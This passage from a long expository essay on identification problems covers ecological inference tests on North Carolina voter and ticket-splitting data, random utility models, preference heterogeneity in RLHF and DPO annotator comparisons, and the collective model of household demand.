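| Goodman | 17.5 | 84.8 | 8.1 | 67 |
| King | 13.8 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 72 |
| Rosen and colleagues | 17.8 | 83.3 | 12.3 | 66 |
| Debiased estimator | 17.6 | 84.2 | 28.7 | 67 |

All four methods correctly found that Black voters were far more Democratic than white voters, but all four exaggerated the difference. They overstated Black Democratic registration by between 9.5 and 12 points. (The paper's text says about 10 to 20 points, but its detailed results give the narrower range.)

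Adjusting for covariates did little to improve accuracy in this comparison. The debiased estimator came about 5 points closer to the true gap than King's model did, but Goodman's regression came just as close without any covariates. Kuriwaki and McCartan suggest that among precincts equally far from a city, the racial mix may not vary enough for the adjustment to help much.

The methods also understated their uncertainty. The test covers nine quantities, one for each combination of three racial groups and three registration outcomes (Democrat, Republican or neither). An interval of two standard errors on either side of an estimate should contain the truth about 95% of the time. It did so for two of the nine quantities with the debiased estimator, two with the count model, one with Goodman's regression and none with King's model.

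The debiased estimator's intervals did well in McCartan and Kuriwaki's simulations, but CAR held in those simulations. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample and doesn't include any error caused by a false assumption.

### Why the methods exaggerated the gap

Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more Democratic than Black voters in mixed precincts, which violates CAR unless the covariates account for the difference. Those heavily Black precincts also have the most influence on the estimate, because they lie nearest the end of the line where the analyst reads off the Black rate. Only 17 precincts were more than 90% Black.

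Two invented precincts of equal size show how this produces the error.

| Precinct | Black share of voters | Black voters who are Democrats | White voters who are Democrats | All voters who are Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly white | 20% | 65% | 20% | 29% |
| Mostly Black | 80% | 80% | 20% | 68% |

Across both precincts, 77% of Black voters and 20% of white voters are Democrats, a gap of 57 points. Goodman's line through the two precincts' totals gives estimates of 81% and 16%, a gap of 65 points.

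The estimate for Black voters is higher than the true rate in either precinct. The total rises from 29% to 68% partly because the second precinct has more Black voters and partly because its Black voters are more Democratic. The regression attributes the whole rise to the number of Black voters, then extends the line past the data. It also gets the white rate wrong, although white voters behave the same way in both precincts. The North Carolina estimates were also too high for Black voters and too low for white voters.

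### Hispanic voters and Libertarians

Hispanic voters made up only 5% of registrants, and no precinct was more than 27% Hispanic. To estimate their behaviour, a regression has to extend its line from 27% to 100%, and the results were far off. Goodman's regression implied that Hispanic voters avoided the Democratic Party, while King's model implied that they were as Democratic as Black voters. King's estimate was 53 points too high, even though its standard error was only about 1 point.

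An analyst could have noticed one warning sign without knowing the truth. Kuriwaki and McCartan had to run King's model separately for each kind of registration, and its estimates for Hispanic voters were 86% Democratic, 28% neither party and 0.3% Republican, which add up to 114%.

The debiased estimator did much better on the share of Hispanic voters who were Democrats, estimating 29% when the true figure was 33%. But it overestimated the share outside the two main parties, at 64% instead of 49%, and underestimated the share who were Republicans, so its accuracy on Democrats may have been partly luck.

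The count model had a different weakness: its estimates depended heavily on how the analyst classified a small group of voters. The results above come from a version that grouped registered Libertarians with unaffiliated voters. Libertarians were only 0.6% of registrants, or roughly 30,000 people. When Kuriwaki and McCartan made them a separate category, the estimate of Black Democratic registration fell from 83% to 42%, which is 31 points below the truth. Estimated Black Republican registration rose from 1% to 23%. The estimated gap between Black and white Democratic registration shrank from 66 points to about 15. An expert could therefore have reported either extreme or rather mild polarization from the same data, depending on how they classified Libertarians.

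These figures are all statewide, and estimates for a single place can be worse. Kuriwaki and McCartan cite a 2015 comparison that used voter files from five states, in which King's model and the count model were off by about 15 points in the average precinct.

### Ticket splitting

A ticket splitter votes for one party's candidate for president and another party's candidate for a different office. Election officials in some states release anonymous records of whole ballots, so researchers can count ticket splitters exactly. In the 2020 records that Kuriwaki and McCartan used, 5.2% of people who voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump chose the other party's candidate for the House of Representatives. The researchers then gave each method only the precinct totals for the two offices, in 63 congressional districts.

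Most of the estimates were too low. In part of Wisconsin's 8th district, 16% of Biden voters also voted for the Republican congressman, Michael Gallagher. The regression line gave an estimate of 9% and implied that 102% of Trump voters had voted for Gallagher.

The count model's estimates were too low by 2 or 3 points in more than half of the districts, an error about half the size of the typical rate. King's model was somewhat more accurate, though it also tended to be too low. A regression that kept its estimates between 0 and 100% had an average error of 3.4 points, and adding covariates modestly improved its accuracy. Most of those covariates were crude because they described whole counties, while the units were precincts.

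Søren Thomsen's method, published in 1987, was the most accurate. It assumes that each voter has an underlying leaning on each office and estimates how closely the two leanings are correlated. Unlike the other methods, it does not use the accounting identity. Its estimates were also too low on the whole. Kuriwaki and McCartan found that it does well mainly when the true rates are small, so it may not do as well on other problems.

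The errors again came from the most one-sided places. Biden and Trump voters were both least likely to split their tickets where nearly all their neighbours had voted for the same presidential candidate as they had. Adjusting for a precinct's political leaning wouldn't help much, because that leaning is also the group share.

Goodman's regression exaggerated racial differences and underestimated ticket splitting for the same reason. In the earlier model, it estimates b + c, the difference between neighbours plus the difference between places, while the true gap includes only a fraction of c. In both tests b and c had the same sign, so the regression made the groups look more different than they were. When Biden voters and Trump voters look too different, too few of them appear to have crossed party lines. For the Wallace vote, b and c had opposite signs, and the estimated difference was in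 the wrong direction.

An analyst who knew which situation applied could at least predict the direction of the error. The totals alone don't reveal it.

### Would a sensitivity analysis have helped?

Kuriwaki and McCartan also applied their sensitivity analysis to three examples, again using the observed covariates as benchmarks for an unobserved factor.

The analysis clearly showed that the estimate for the Wallace vote could be badly biased. Leaving out each county's state could have caused a bias of nearly 100 points, and a factor even a tenth as important could account for the entire mistaken 10-point gap.

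In the North Carolina benchmarks, no observed covariate could have caused a bias of as much as 10 points. Kuriwaki and McCartan couldn't think of a missing factor strong enough to erase the racial gap and remained confident that it was real, which the voter file confirms. But relying on the benchmarks would have led to too much confidence in the size of the gap. The estimate was about 10 points too large, an error at least as big as any the benchmarks suggested.

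The possible biases in the ticket-splitting estimate were small, but the estimate itself was only about 1 percentage point. Kuriwaki and McCartan concluded that adding covariates could reasonably change it.

So the analysis was useful for judging whether a large difference existed, but less so for judging its size. It also depends on observed covariates that resemble the missing factor. In North Carolina, the trouble came from the racial mix of the precinct itself, which can't serve as a covariate.

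### The dispute between Freedman and King

King's 1997 book, *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, said that its method gave realistic estimates of uncertainty and came with diagnostics that could detect when its assumptions failed. David Freedman and three colleagues tested the method on data with known answers. In their 1998 review, *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem*, they called King's announcement of a solution premature, reporting that the method's results were far from the truth and its diagnostics were unreliable. Goodman's regression gave estimates similar to those from King's method, while the neighbourhood model, which assumes that groups in the same place behave alike, was more accurate.

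In *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, King (1999) replied that the critics had misunderstood earlier work, his approach and even their own analyses. He also complained that they had refused to share their data and software when he and the journal's editor asked. The complaint is fair, because a test that nobody else can rerun is weak evidence against a method. It doesn't apply to the North Carolina test, which uses a public voter file.

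The North Carolina results support part of Freedman's case. The standard errors from King's model were far too small. For Black and white voters, the model estimated Democratic registration worse than Goodman's regression did, but Republican and unaffiliated registration better. Freedman objected that an analyst can't tell from the diagnostics whether the model's assumptions hold. King could answer that his method needs them to hold and that covariates can make them more plausible, but neither point meets that objection.

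The case for the neighbourhood model is weaker. In the two invented precincts above, it would put Democratic registration at 60% for Black voters and 37% for white voters, a gap of 23 points. The true gap is 57 points, so its error is much larger than that of Goodman's method. The neighbourhood model does better only when neighbours from different groups behave much alike. That may be why it did better on Freedman's data sets, and it would do much worse where voting divides sharply by race.

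The disagreement also had a legal side, because the neighbourhood model came out of a voting-rights case against Los Angeles County, tried in 1989. Freedman and colleagues had been consultants for the law firm that defended the county. A method that makes groups look similar helps the defendant in such a case. In *Statistics Without Substance* (1991), the political scientist Bernard Grofman argued that Freedman's side misunderstood the law and demanded so much precision that minority plaintiffs could almost never win.

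### Estimates in voting-rights cases

The legal demand for these estimates comes largely from *Thornburg v. Gingles*, a 1986 Supreme Court case about whether an electoral map weakens a minority's votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), challengers had to show that the minority was large and compact enough to form a majority in a district, that its members voted alike, and that the white majority voted together strongly enough to usually defeat the minority's candidate. The second and third requirements are about how racial groups vote, which experts estimate from precinct totals. Some scholars took the rulings of the late 1980s to mean that experts shouldn't control for covariates, because courts were asking whether voting was racially polarized, not why. Kuriwaki and McCartan disagree, and would use covariates to make CAR plausible,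 then average the results to get each group's overall rate.

In *Louisiana v. Callais*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on 29 April 2026 that Louisiana's map, which had a second majority-Black district, was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. Challengers must now use the estimates to show racial bloc voting that party affiliation can't explain. The people who had sued for the second district had evidence that Black and white voters consistently supported different candidates, but the Court found it insufficient because their analysis didn't control for party. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that a link between race and party used to be practically part of the challengers' case, because it indicated that the minority was united and that the majority would outvote it.

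After *Callais*, even perfectly accurate North Carolina estimates wouldn't be enough, because they compare how often racial groups choose each party. The Court's example of suitable evidence is a difference within a party, such as white Democrats refusing to support Black candidates in a Democratic primary. Experts can still apply ecological inference to primary results. For general elections, they may need to estimate how Black and white members of the same party voted, which means working with smaller groups. Black Republicans make up about 0.6% of North Carolina's registrants, about the same share as Libertarians.

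## What choice frequencies and anonymous comparisons reveal

Ecological inference estimates averages for groups. Economists have tried to recover the whole distribution of preferences from choice frequencies, the shares of people who choose each option from different sets of options.

The usual framework for studying choice frequencies is the *random utility model*, which goes back to work by Block and Marschak around 1960. Each person ranks all the options and picks the highest-ranked one available. The observer doesn't see the rankings or who chose what, only the share of people who choose each option from each *menu*, or set of available options. Nobody's choice affects anyone else's, so the observer doesn't have to account for influence weights or the rule of interaction. These shares are much better evidence than a jointly produced outcome such as a clean carpet, but they aren't always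 enough to recover people's preferences.

### Two populations with the same frequencies

Suppose an office kitchen stocks apples (a), bananas (b), carrots (c) and dates (d), and two different groups of people might be using it.

- Population 1: half rank them a > b > c > d, and half rank them b > a > d > c.
- Population 2: half rank them a > b > d > c, and half rank them b > a > c > d.

No ranking occurs in both populations. Now consider every menu with at least two snacks on it.

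| On offer | Number of menus | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples and bananas, with or without the others | 4 | 50% apples, 50% bananas | 50% apples, 50% bananas |
| Apples but not bananas | 3 | 100% apples | 100% apples |
| Bananas but not apples | 3 | 100% bananas | 100% bananas |
| Only carrots and dates | 1 | 50% carrots, 50% dates | 50% carrots, 50% dates |

The frequencies match on all eleven menus, so no amount of such data could distinguish the populations. Peter Fishburn published this example in 1998, and Turansick's *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (2021) starts from it to develop a general theory.

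The difference is that the people who like apples best choose the carrots in Population 1, while the people who like bananas best choose them in Population 2. If the apples and bananas run out, a machine should offer an apple lover carrots in Population 1 and dates in Population 2.

The frequencies do show that everyone prefers apples and bananas to carrots and dates. What remains unknown fits in a small table.

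| | Carrots over dates | Dates over carrots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples over bananas | t | 50% − t | 50% |
| Bananas over apples | 50% − t | t | 50% |

Population 1 has t = 50% and Population 2 has t = 0, but any value in between fits too. This is another ecological inference problem, so the Duncan–Davis bounds apply. They don't narrow down t here, but if 90% of people chose apples over bananas and 90% chose carrots over dates, at least 80% would have to prefer both apples and carrots.

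### When the distribution is unique

With three options or fewer, the choice frequencies from all the menus determine the distribution of rankings. Suppose 60% of people choose bananas over carrots, but only 25% choose bananas when apples are also available. The other 35% must prefer apples to bananas and bananas to carrots, which is a complete ranking of the three. Similar subtractions give the shares of the other rankings.

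With four options, subtraction gives the share of people who rank apples first and bananas second, and the share who rank carrots third and dates last, but not the share who do both.

Turansick works out exactly when data on four or more options still have only one explanation. Uniqueness fails if the data allow two rankings that have the same options in the top places but order both those options and the remaining ones differently. In Population 1, for example, both rankings start with apples and bananas, in different orders, so swapping their bottom halves produces Population 2. Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, prove that two populations have the same choice frequencies exactly when a series of such swaps turns one into the other.

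By contrast, a population split between a > b > c > d and b > a > c > d is identified. Everyone in it ranks carrots above dates, so a swap changes nothing.

An analyst can run this test on the frequencies alone, but a large and varied population will probably fail it. With four or more options, if at least a few people hold each possible ranking, more than one distribution of rankings always fits the frequencies. The logit model, one of the most widely used models of choice, gives every ranking some probability, so data that fit it also fit other distributions of rankings.

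### Restricting what people may want

Another approach is to assume that some preferences, or combinations of preferences, don't occur. Suppose people differ only in how much they like sweet things. If we order them from the least to the most fond of sweetness, the preferred snack in any pair may change from the less sweet to the sweeter one, but it never changes back. Economists call this condition *single-crossing*, and it makes the distribution of preferences unique.

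Bananas are sweeter than apples, and dates are sweeter than carrots. In Population 1, half the people choose the sweeter snack from both pairs and half choose the less sweet one from both, so single-crossing holds. In Population 2, everybody chooses the sweeter snack from one pair and the less sweet snack from the other, so single-crossing fails. An observer who assumes single-crossing by sweetness will conclude that the kitchen serves Population 1. But if the observer had ordered the snacks by some quality that bananas have more of than apples, and carrots more of than dates, the same assumption would have led to Population 2. The observer can't use the frequencies to choose between the two orderings.

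*The limits of identification in discrete choice* (Chambers and Turansick, 2025) shows how much such restrictions must rule out. An analyst who lists in advance the rankings people may have can include at most (n − 2)·2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 rankings of n options if the choice frequencies are to identify the distribution of rankings.

| Options | Possible rankings | Most that an identified list can contain | Most that single-crossing allows |
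|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 | 11 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 | 37 |

With nine options, the analyst has to rule out more than 99.5% of the possible rankings by assumption. That may be reasonable for options with an obvious order, such as temperatures, but it's hard to defend for the ways a family might arrange its kitchen.

Expected utility, a different kind of restriction, assumes that a person values a lottery at the average of its prizes' values, weighted by their probabilities. Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that, under this assumption, the frequencies of choices between lotteries determine the distribution of preferences.

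A coin toss shows why expected utility restores uniqueness. Each person chooses one of four tickets, which pay an apple or a banana on heads and carrots or dates on tails. Someone who follows expected utility and prefers apples to bananas and carrots to dates will take the apple-and-carrots ticket. In Population 1, half the people take that ticket and half take bananas and dates. In Population 2, half take apples and dates, and half take bananas and carrots. A single choice of ticket reveals two of one person's preferences, which the earlier menus couldn't do. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin 2020) gives this as the general reason for the result.

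Real people often violate expected utility. In *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, Lin (2026) proves that choice frequencies still determine a unique distribution of preferences under a standard model of disappointment aversion. But the distribution isn't unique under weighted expected utility, another mild generalization, when there are four or more prizes. Choice frequencies also can't fully test whether people follow expected utility. Lin's earlier paper constructs a population whose choice frequencies look exactly like expected utility although no member follows it, because the members' departures cancel out.

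### Following the same person

A more direct remedy is to record two choices by the same person. If those who took apples over bananas are seen to have also taken carrots over dates, the observer can then rule out Population 2 without assuming anything about sweetness or lotteries. Lin proves more generally that knowing how often people make each combination of choices, across any number of menus, uniquely determines the distribution of preferences, whatever those preferences are.

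Lin admits that this is a lot to observe. But it suggests putting effort into collecting repeated choices from the same people, since a second choice by the same person can reveal something that a million choices by different people can't.

### Comparisons for training language models

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), language model developers show people called annotators two responses to a prompt and ask them to pick the better one. The developers train a reward model to give each response a score that predicts these picks, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model on the picks without a separate reward model. Both methods usually treat the data as pooled comparisons, which are judgments from many people with no record of who gave which.

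Both also tend to assume that one set of scores describes everybody. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person picks response A over response B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and r is the person's reward for each response. This is the Boltzmann rule that governed Alice's window, applied to two responses.

*Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) shows that choices from one menu can reveal the shares of different types of people only if each type can be paired with a different option that it might choose. Choices between two responses therefore can't reveal the shares of three types.

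Even two types can be invisible. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, describe each person by a list of weights β on features of a response, such as its relevance or style. Suppose half the annotators have weights β and the other half have exactly the opposite, −β. If z is the difference in reward between two responses for someone in the first half, the overall chance of picking A is

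½·σ(z) + ½·σ(−z) = ½

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). This holds for every pair of responses and for any size of β. As with Alice and Bob's window, opposed camps look the same as a population that doesn't care, and collecting more pairs doesn't help.

### Why nobody can learn the average from anonymous data

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous comparisons can't reliably reveal even which of two responses has the higher average reward. A developer might need only that ranking, not the whole distribution.

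An example shows how such a proof can go. In one population, 80% of people prefer A by 1 point and 20% prefer B by 6 points. Members of the majority pick A about 73% of the time, and members of the minority almost never do, so A wins 58.5% of comparisons. But B has the higher average reward, since A's average advantage is 0.8·1 − 0.2·6 = −0.4. In another population, everyone prefers A by about 0.34 points. A again wins 58.5% of comparisons, but here A has the higher average reward. A method that uses only the comparisons must give the same answer for both populations, so it will be wrong about one of them.

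This happens because σ flattens out at both ends. Someone who prefers B by 6 points already picks it 99.8% of the time. If that preference grew to 60 points, their picks would hardly change, but the average could change a lot. Shirali and colleagues show that the same problem arises beyond Bradley–Terry, in any continuous model of how rewards turn into picks, as long as there are at least two responses and two types of people.

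They target the average reward partly because other ways of combining rewards, such as maximizing the reward of the worst-off type, can give different answers for reward functions that fit the same data equally well. They also say that the choice of target is a social question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Standard training on pooled comparisons ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count instead of maximizing average reward, and this rule can work against minorities. *The Sign Estimator* similarly finds that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

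At the other extreme, suppose every type of person labels every pair. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that one type picks A over B are e^Δ, where Δ is that type's difference in reward. Multiplying across types gives the odds that a unanimous verdict favours A:

P(all pick A) / P(all pick B) = e^(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ)

Taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of types, k, gives the difference in average reward. So the developer can learn the average by training only on unanimous verdicts.

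This method is meant to learn about disagreement, yet it discards every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly must also discard these comparisons if it is to reliably find the best average. If ten types were each equally likely to choose either option, they would all agree on only about one pair in 500. Learning a separate reward model for each type and averaging them wastes less data, but takes more computation to train and more storage.

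In a test with three simulated types of people, who liked long, short and medium-length text, training on unanimous verdicts raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The researchers got a verdict for every pair by asking the simulated people again until they agreed, so the improvement required many more labels.

### Asking about three responses

Chidambaram and colleagues propose an easier change, showing each annotator three responses instead of two. Suppose length is the only feature, with a value of −1 for the short response, 0 for the medium one and 1 for the long one. A person who puts a weight of 2 on length usually picks the long response, and a person with a weight of −2 usually picks the short one.

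| Population | Any two responses | Picks medium from all three |
|---|---|---|
| Half have weight 2, half have weight −2 | 50/50 | 12% |
| Half have weight 1, half have weight −1 | 50/50 | 24% |
| Everyone has weight 0 | 50/50 | 33% |

Few people in opposed camps like the compromise best, so the share who pick it indicates how strongly the group disagrees. Each person still answers only one question and can stay anonymous.

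The general result comes from a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues. With at least three options and unlimited people, one choice per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of β under some further conditions. The responses must vary enough in their features, people's weights must be unrelated to which responses they see, and extreme weights must not be too common.

This result is consistent with Fishburn's example, in which menus of three and four options weren't enough, because Chidambaram and colleagues assume much more. In their model, rewards are weighted sums of known features, and the randomness in each person's choices has exactly the logit form. The theorem identifies weights within that model but doesn't show that the model is right.

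Many comparisons from each person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of weights, and a realistic reward model has a huge number of them.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the proposal on simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice, and an algorithm sorted people into types and trained a model for each type. For the two opposites, the best models predicted 58% of preferences correctly after three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% after two-way choices. For the third personality, accuracy was slightly lower after three-way choices, at 63% compared with 65%. Models trained with everyone's type known, and with plenty of data, scored between 71% and 77%. A third option therefore helped with the opposite personalities, as the theory predicted, but most of the gap between their models and those trained on known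 types remained.

### Asking twice, or allowing "neither"

An even split has a further possible explanation, which is that many annotators had no preference and picked something because the form required it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which kinds of feedback can separate the explanations. For a single comparison between A and B, they define three quantities:

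- μ, the overall lean, which runs from −1 (everyone picks B) to 1 (everyone picks A)
- τ, the persistent disagreement, which is the variance between people in their own average leans
- α, the share of responses that would be "neither" if the form allowed it

Consider three extreme ways to get an even split.

| Population | μ | τ | α | Pooled picks | Same person agrees with their earlier pick | Says "neither" if allowed |
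|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50/50 | 50% | 0% |
| Two fixed camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50/50 | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50/50 | 50% | 100% |

Pooled picks identify only μ. Asking the same people repeated questions also identifies τ, and allowing "neither" as an answer identifies α. A developer needs both changes to learn all three.

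Persistent disagreement, τ, is twice the difference between the rate at which two different people disagree and the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. For example, if A gets 60% of the picks, two random people disagree 48% of the time. If people contradict themselves 18% of the time, τ is 2·(0.48 − 0.18) = 0.6. The repeats also limit α, because τ can't exceed 1 − α − μ². Here μ is 0.2, so at most 36% of responses would have been "neither".

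The three populations call for different responses. If everyone wavers, a developer can reasonably average the answers. If people fall into fixed camps, it might make sense to give each camp its own model. If nobody has a preference, the system could ask a better question or leave the matter alone. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test based on pooled picks can reliably distinguish these cases. Their experiments use only synthetic data built to match the theory, so they don't show how common each case is among real annotators.

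The model relies on two assumptions that could easily fail. The first is that people with no preference pick A or B with equal probability. If they tend to pick the longer response, for instance, pooled picks don't even identify μ. The second is that people's first answers don't influence their second. Annotators who remember their first answer and repeat it for consistency would look like people with a fixed preference.

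Repeating one question also doesn't show how preferences on different questions are related. In the office kitchen, asking everyone twice about carrots and dates would reveal two stable groups, but not which group likes apples. Shirali and colleagues therefore use pairs of labels in which the same person may have judged two different comparisons. These pairs provide enough information about the spread of preferences to improve on standard DPO, but not enough to fully identify the average reward.

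### Answers without a stable preference

All of these methods assume that annotators have preferences to find, even if some are allowed to say "neither". In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have none on the value-laden questions that matter most in training AI. They draw on sixty years of survey research. In 1964, for example, Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers. Other people form a preference only when asked, so the wording of the question affects it. More people choose a treatment when they are told it has a 90% survival rate than when they are told it has a 10% death rate.

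Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two data sets of ratings from 0 to 100. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor that differed only in wording. These cases are not typical. Across 281 pairs of ratings of equivalent requests, 71% differed by 15 points or less and 17% by more than 30.

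The more consistent annotators also rated requests as more harmful, by about 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The verdicts therefore depend on which annotators the developer counts, but this doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates every alarming request near 100 will look consistent partly because the scale ends there. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves the resulting models.

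A defender of random utility could reply that inconsistency is no problem, since the model allows a person's ranking to vary. On this view, someone who prefers A on 75% of occasions has a weak preference for A, and a developer can train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the person weighs real considerations differently on different days, but not when the person has no view or when the answer depends on the wording or on which response came first.

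Repeating questions exposes some of these failures but not others. An annotator who always picks whichever response comes first will agree with their earlier answer if the order stays the same, and the habit will be counted in τ as a lasting preference. Showing the pair in reverse order would expose the habit. It's harder to detect annotators who understand the question differently. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, each will be consistent, but they may disagree about every response even though they want the same things from an assistant.

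## Recovering members' preferences from what a group buys

People in the random utility model choose separately, but members of a household often spend from one budget. An observer with only their receipts sees a single list of purchases for several people. Economists have found conditions under which they can infer each member's preferences from such a list.

### The collective model

Economists traditionally treated a household as having one set of preferences, an approach they call the *unitary model*. The *collective model*, which Pierre-André Chiappori introduced in 1988, gives each member their own preferences. It assumes only that the members reach an *efficient* outcome, meaning that no other affordable choice would make one of them better off without making another worse off. The observer knows prices, the household's income and its total purchases, but not who consumed what or how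 the members decided.

Under standard assumptions, an efficient couple, Ann and Bob, behave as if they were maximizing

μ·u_A + (1 − μ)·u_B

within their budget. Here u_A and u_B measure how well off each of them is, and μ is Ann's *Pareto weight*, a kind of influence weight. If μ is 1, Ann decides everything. The weight can change with prices and income, for instance if a higher wage gives Ann more say. Its level depends on the scales chosen for u_A and u_B, so a weight of 0.6 doesn't show that Ann has more power than Bob. If the scales stay fixed, though, a rise in μ does mean that the outcome has moved in her favour.

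When every good is private, any efficient outcome for a couple looks as if they had divided their money and each spent their own part, even if they didn't. The *sharing rule* describes this division and how it changes with prices, income and bargaining power. If the couple also shares some goods, such as heating, one version of the rule divides the money left after they pay for those.

*Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors* (Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori, 2006) defines a *distribution factor* as a variable that influences the household's decision without changing anyone's preferences or the overall budget. Such variables affect only the members' power, and include divorce laws, the ratio of men to women in the local marriage market, and which parent receives a state benefit. In the unitary model, none of these should affect what the household buys.

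### How a couple's demand differs from one person's

Suppose the price of tea rises by a penny, and a shopper gets just enough extra money to afford their old purchases. If the shopper is a single rational consumer, their bread purchases change by the same amount as their tea purchases would if the price of bread rose by a penny instead. Economists list these effects in a table called the *Slutsky matrix*, which is symmetric for one such consumer.

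A couple's table needn't be, because a price change can also shift power between them. Martin Browning and Chiappori showed in 1998 that it has the form

S = Σ + R

where Σ is symmetric and R contains the effects of shifts in power. In a couple, power is a single number. Any shift in it therefore changes purchases in the same proportions, so the columns of R are all multiples of one column. In a group of n people, R can combine up to n − 1 such patterns. Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *Characterizing Group Behavior*, sum this up as "how you consume is how many you are". They also prove a converse: near any given set of prices, a smooth demand that has this structure could come from some efficient group of that size.

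Testing this structure for a couple requires data on at least five goods. *The Economics of the Family* (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss, 2010) describes tests on Canadian and Turkish data. In both countries, single people's purchases were consistent with a symmetric table. Couples' purchases were consistent with the two-person form but clearly not with a symmetric table. The Turkish study also found that traditional rural households looked like single decision makers, and that children over 16 seemed to have a say.

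Distribution factors provide another test. If a new divorce law raises spending on Ann's clothes by £4 and cuts spending on Bob's by £2, then a benefit that raises spending on Ann's clothes by £2 should cut spending on Bob's by £1. The law and the benefit affect spending only by shifting power between Ann and Bob, so their effects should be in the same proportions.

### Why total purchases aren't enough

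Even if a couple's purchases fit the collective model perfectly, they don't generally reveal the members' preferences. Suppose Ann and Bob each care a little about the other, so that Ann maximizes u_A + 0.2·u_B and Bob maximizes u_B + 0.2·u_A. If Ann's weight is 0.75, the couple maximize

0.75·(u_A + 0.2·u_B) + 0.25·(u_B + 0.2·u_A) = 0.8·u_A + 0.4·u_B

A selfish couple in which Ann's weight is two thirds would buy the same things, since 0.8 is twice 0.4. In *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior*, Chiappori and Ekeland (2005) use similar mixtures to prove that infinitely many combinations of preferences and weights can explain the same demand, even if the observer knows the members share every good. The observer also can't tell from total purchases whether a household shares everything or nothing.

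Chiappori and Ekeland (2009) prove in *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior* that the parts of the model that matter for judging each member's welfare are generically identified if, for each member, there is at least one good that they don't consume. With two people, this means that each has a good that only they consume. If Bob has no use for Ann's clothes, his preferences can't include any of u_A, because he would then care about her clothes.

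A simple case shows how this works. Suppose Ann would spend fixed shares of the budget on each good if she decided everything, and so would Bob. The couple's actual share for each good is then an average:

household's share = μ·(Ann's share) + (1 − μ)·(Bob's share)

This is the accounting identity from ecological inference, except that the observer doesn't know the weight. Now suppose a distribution factor shifts power towards Ann while prices and income stay the same.

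| Good | Household before | Household after | Ann alone | Bob alone | Bob alone, other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's clothes | 6% | 8% | 12% | 0% | 2% |
| Bob's clothes | 12% | 8% | 0% | 24% | 20% |
| Food | 40% | 45% | 55% | 25% | 30% |
| Housing | 42% | 39% | 33% | 51% | 48% |

The observer sees only the two household columns, but knows that neither person wants the other's clothes. Spending on Ann's clothes rises by a third and spending on Bob's falls by a third, so their weights must have changed in the same proportions. This is only possible if Ann's weight was 0.5 before and 0.67 after, and the rest of the "Ann alone" and "Bob alone" columns follow from these weights.

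Without that knowledge, we could not tell whether Ann's weight had instead risen from 0.4 to 0.6. That rise fits the same purchases if Bob has the preferences in the last column, where he would spend 2% of the budget on Ann's clothes. The exclusion assumption rules out those preferences.

The general theorem assumes that the observer knows which goods are shared and how the household would respond to any change in prices. It doesn't assume fixed shares or require a distribution factor, because changes in prices can shift power too. Browning and colleagues state the theorem for households that buy at least four goods.

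"Generically" means that the result holds except in special cases that a tiny change would remove. One such case is a couple whose weights never change. The "before" and "after" columns in the table would be the same, and the observer couldn't separate Ann's preferences from Bob's. Such a couple behaves exactly like a single consumer, so the households that best fit the unitary model are the ones whose members' preferences are hardest to recover.

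The theorem recovers the members' preferences and weights if they share all goods. If some goods are private, it recovers only how each person ranks different combinations of prices and income, given how the household divides its money. An observer could then tell whether a tax reform would make Ann better off, but not necessarily whether she gets more of the money than Bob.

### Is the exclusion believable?

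Economists most often use clothing as the exclusive good. Women's clothes are mostly for women, but Bob may care how Ann dresses, especially if they go out together. The theorem also treats his clothes and hers as two goods with separate prices, but Browning and colleagues note that these prices tend to move together. In practice, economists have to treat clothing as one good and record how much of it is for each person. That is still enough if they also have a distribution factor.

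Free time is another candidate. Its price is the wage a person gives up, which usually differs between partners. But Ann may enjoy an evening off more if Bob is home too. And if a survey records only paid work, an economist may mistake an evening of cooking and childcare for leisure.

The shared thermostat does not meet the condition, because both people feel the temperature. An observer would also need to see other choices, including at least one that matters to only one of the two people.

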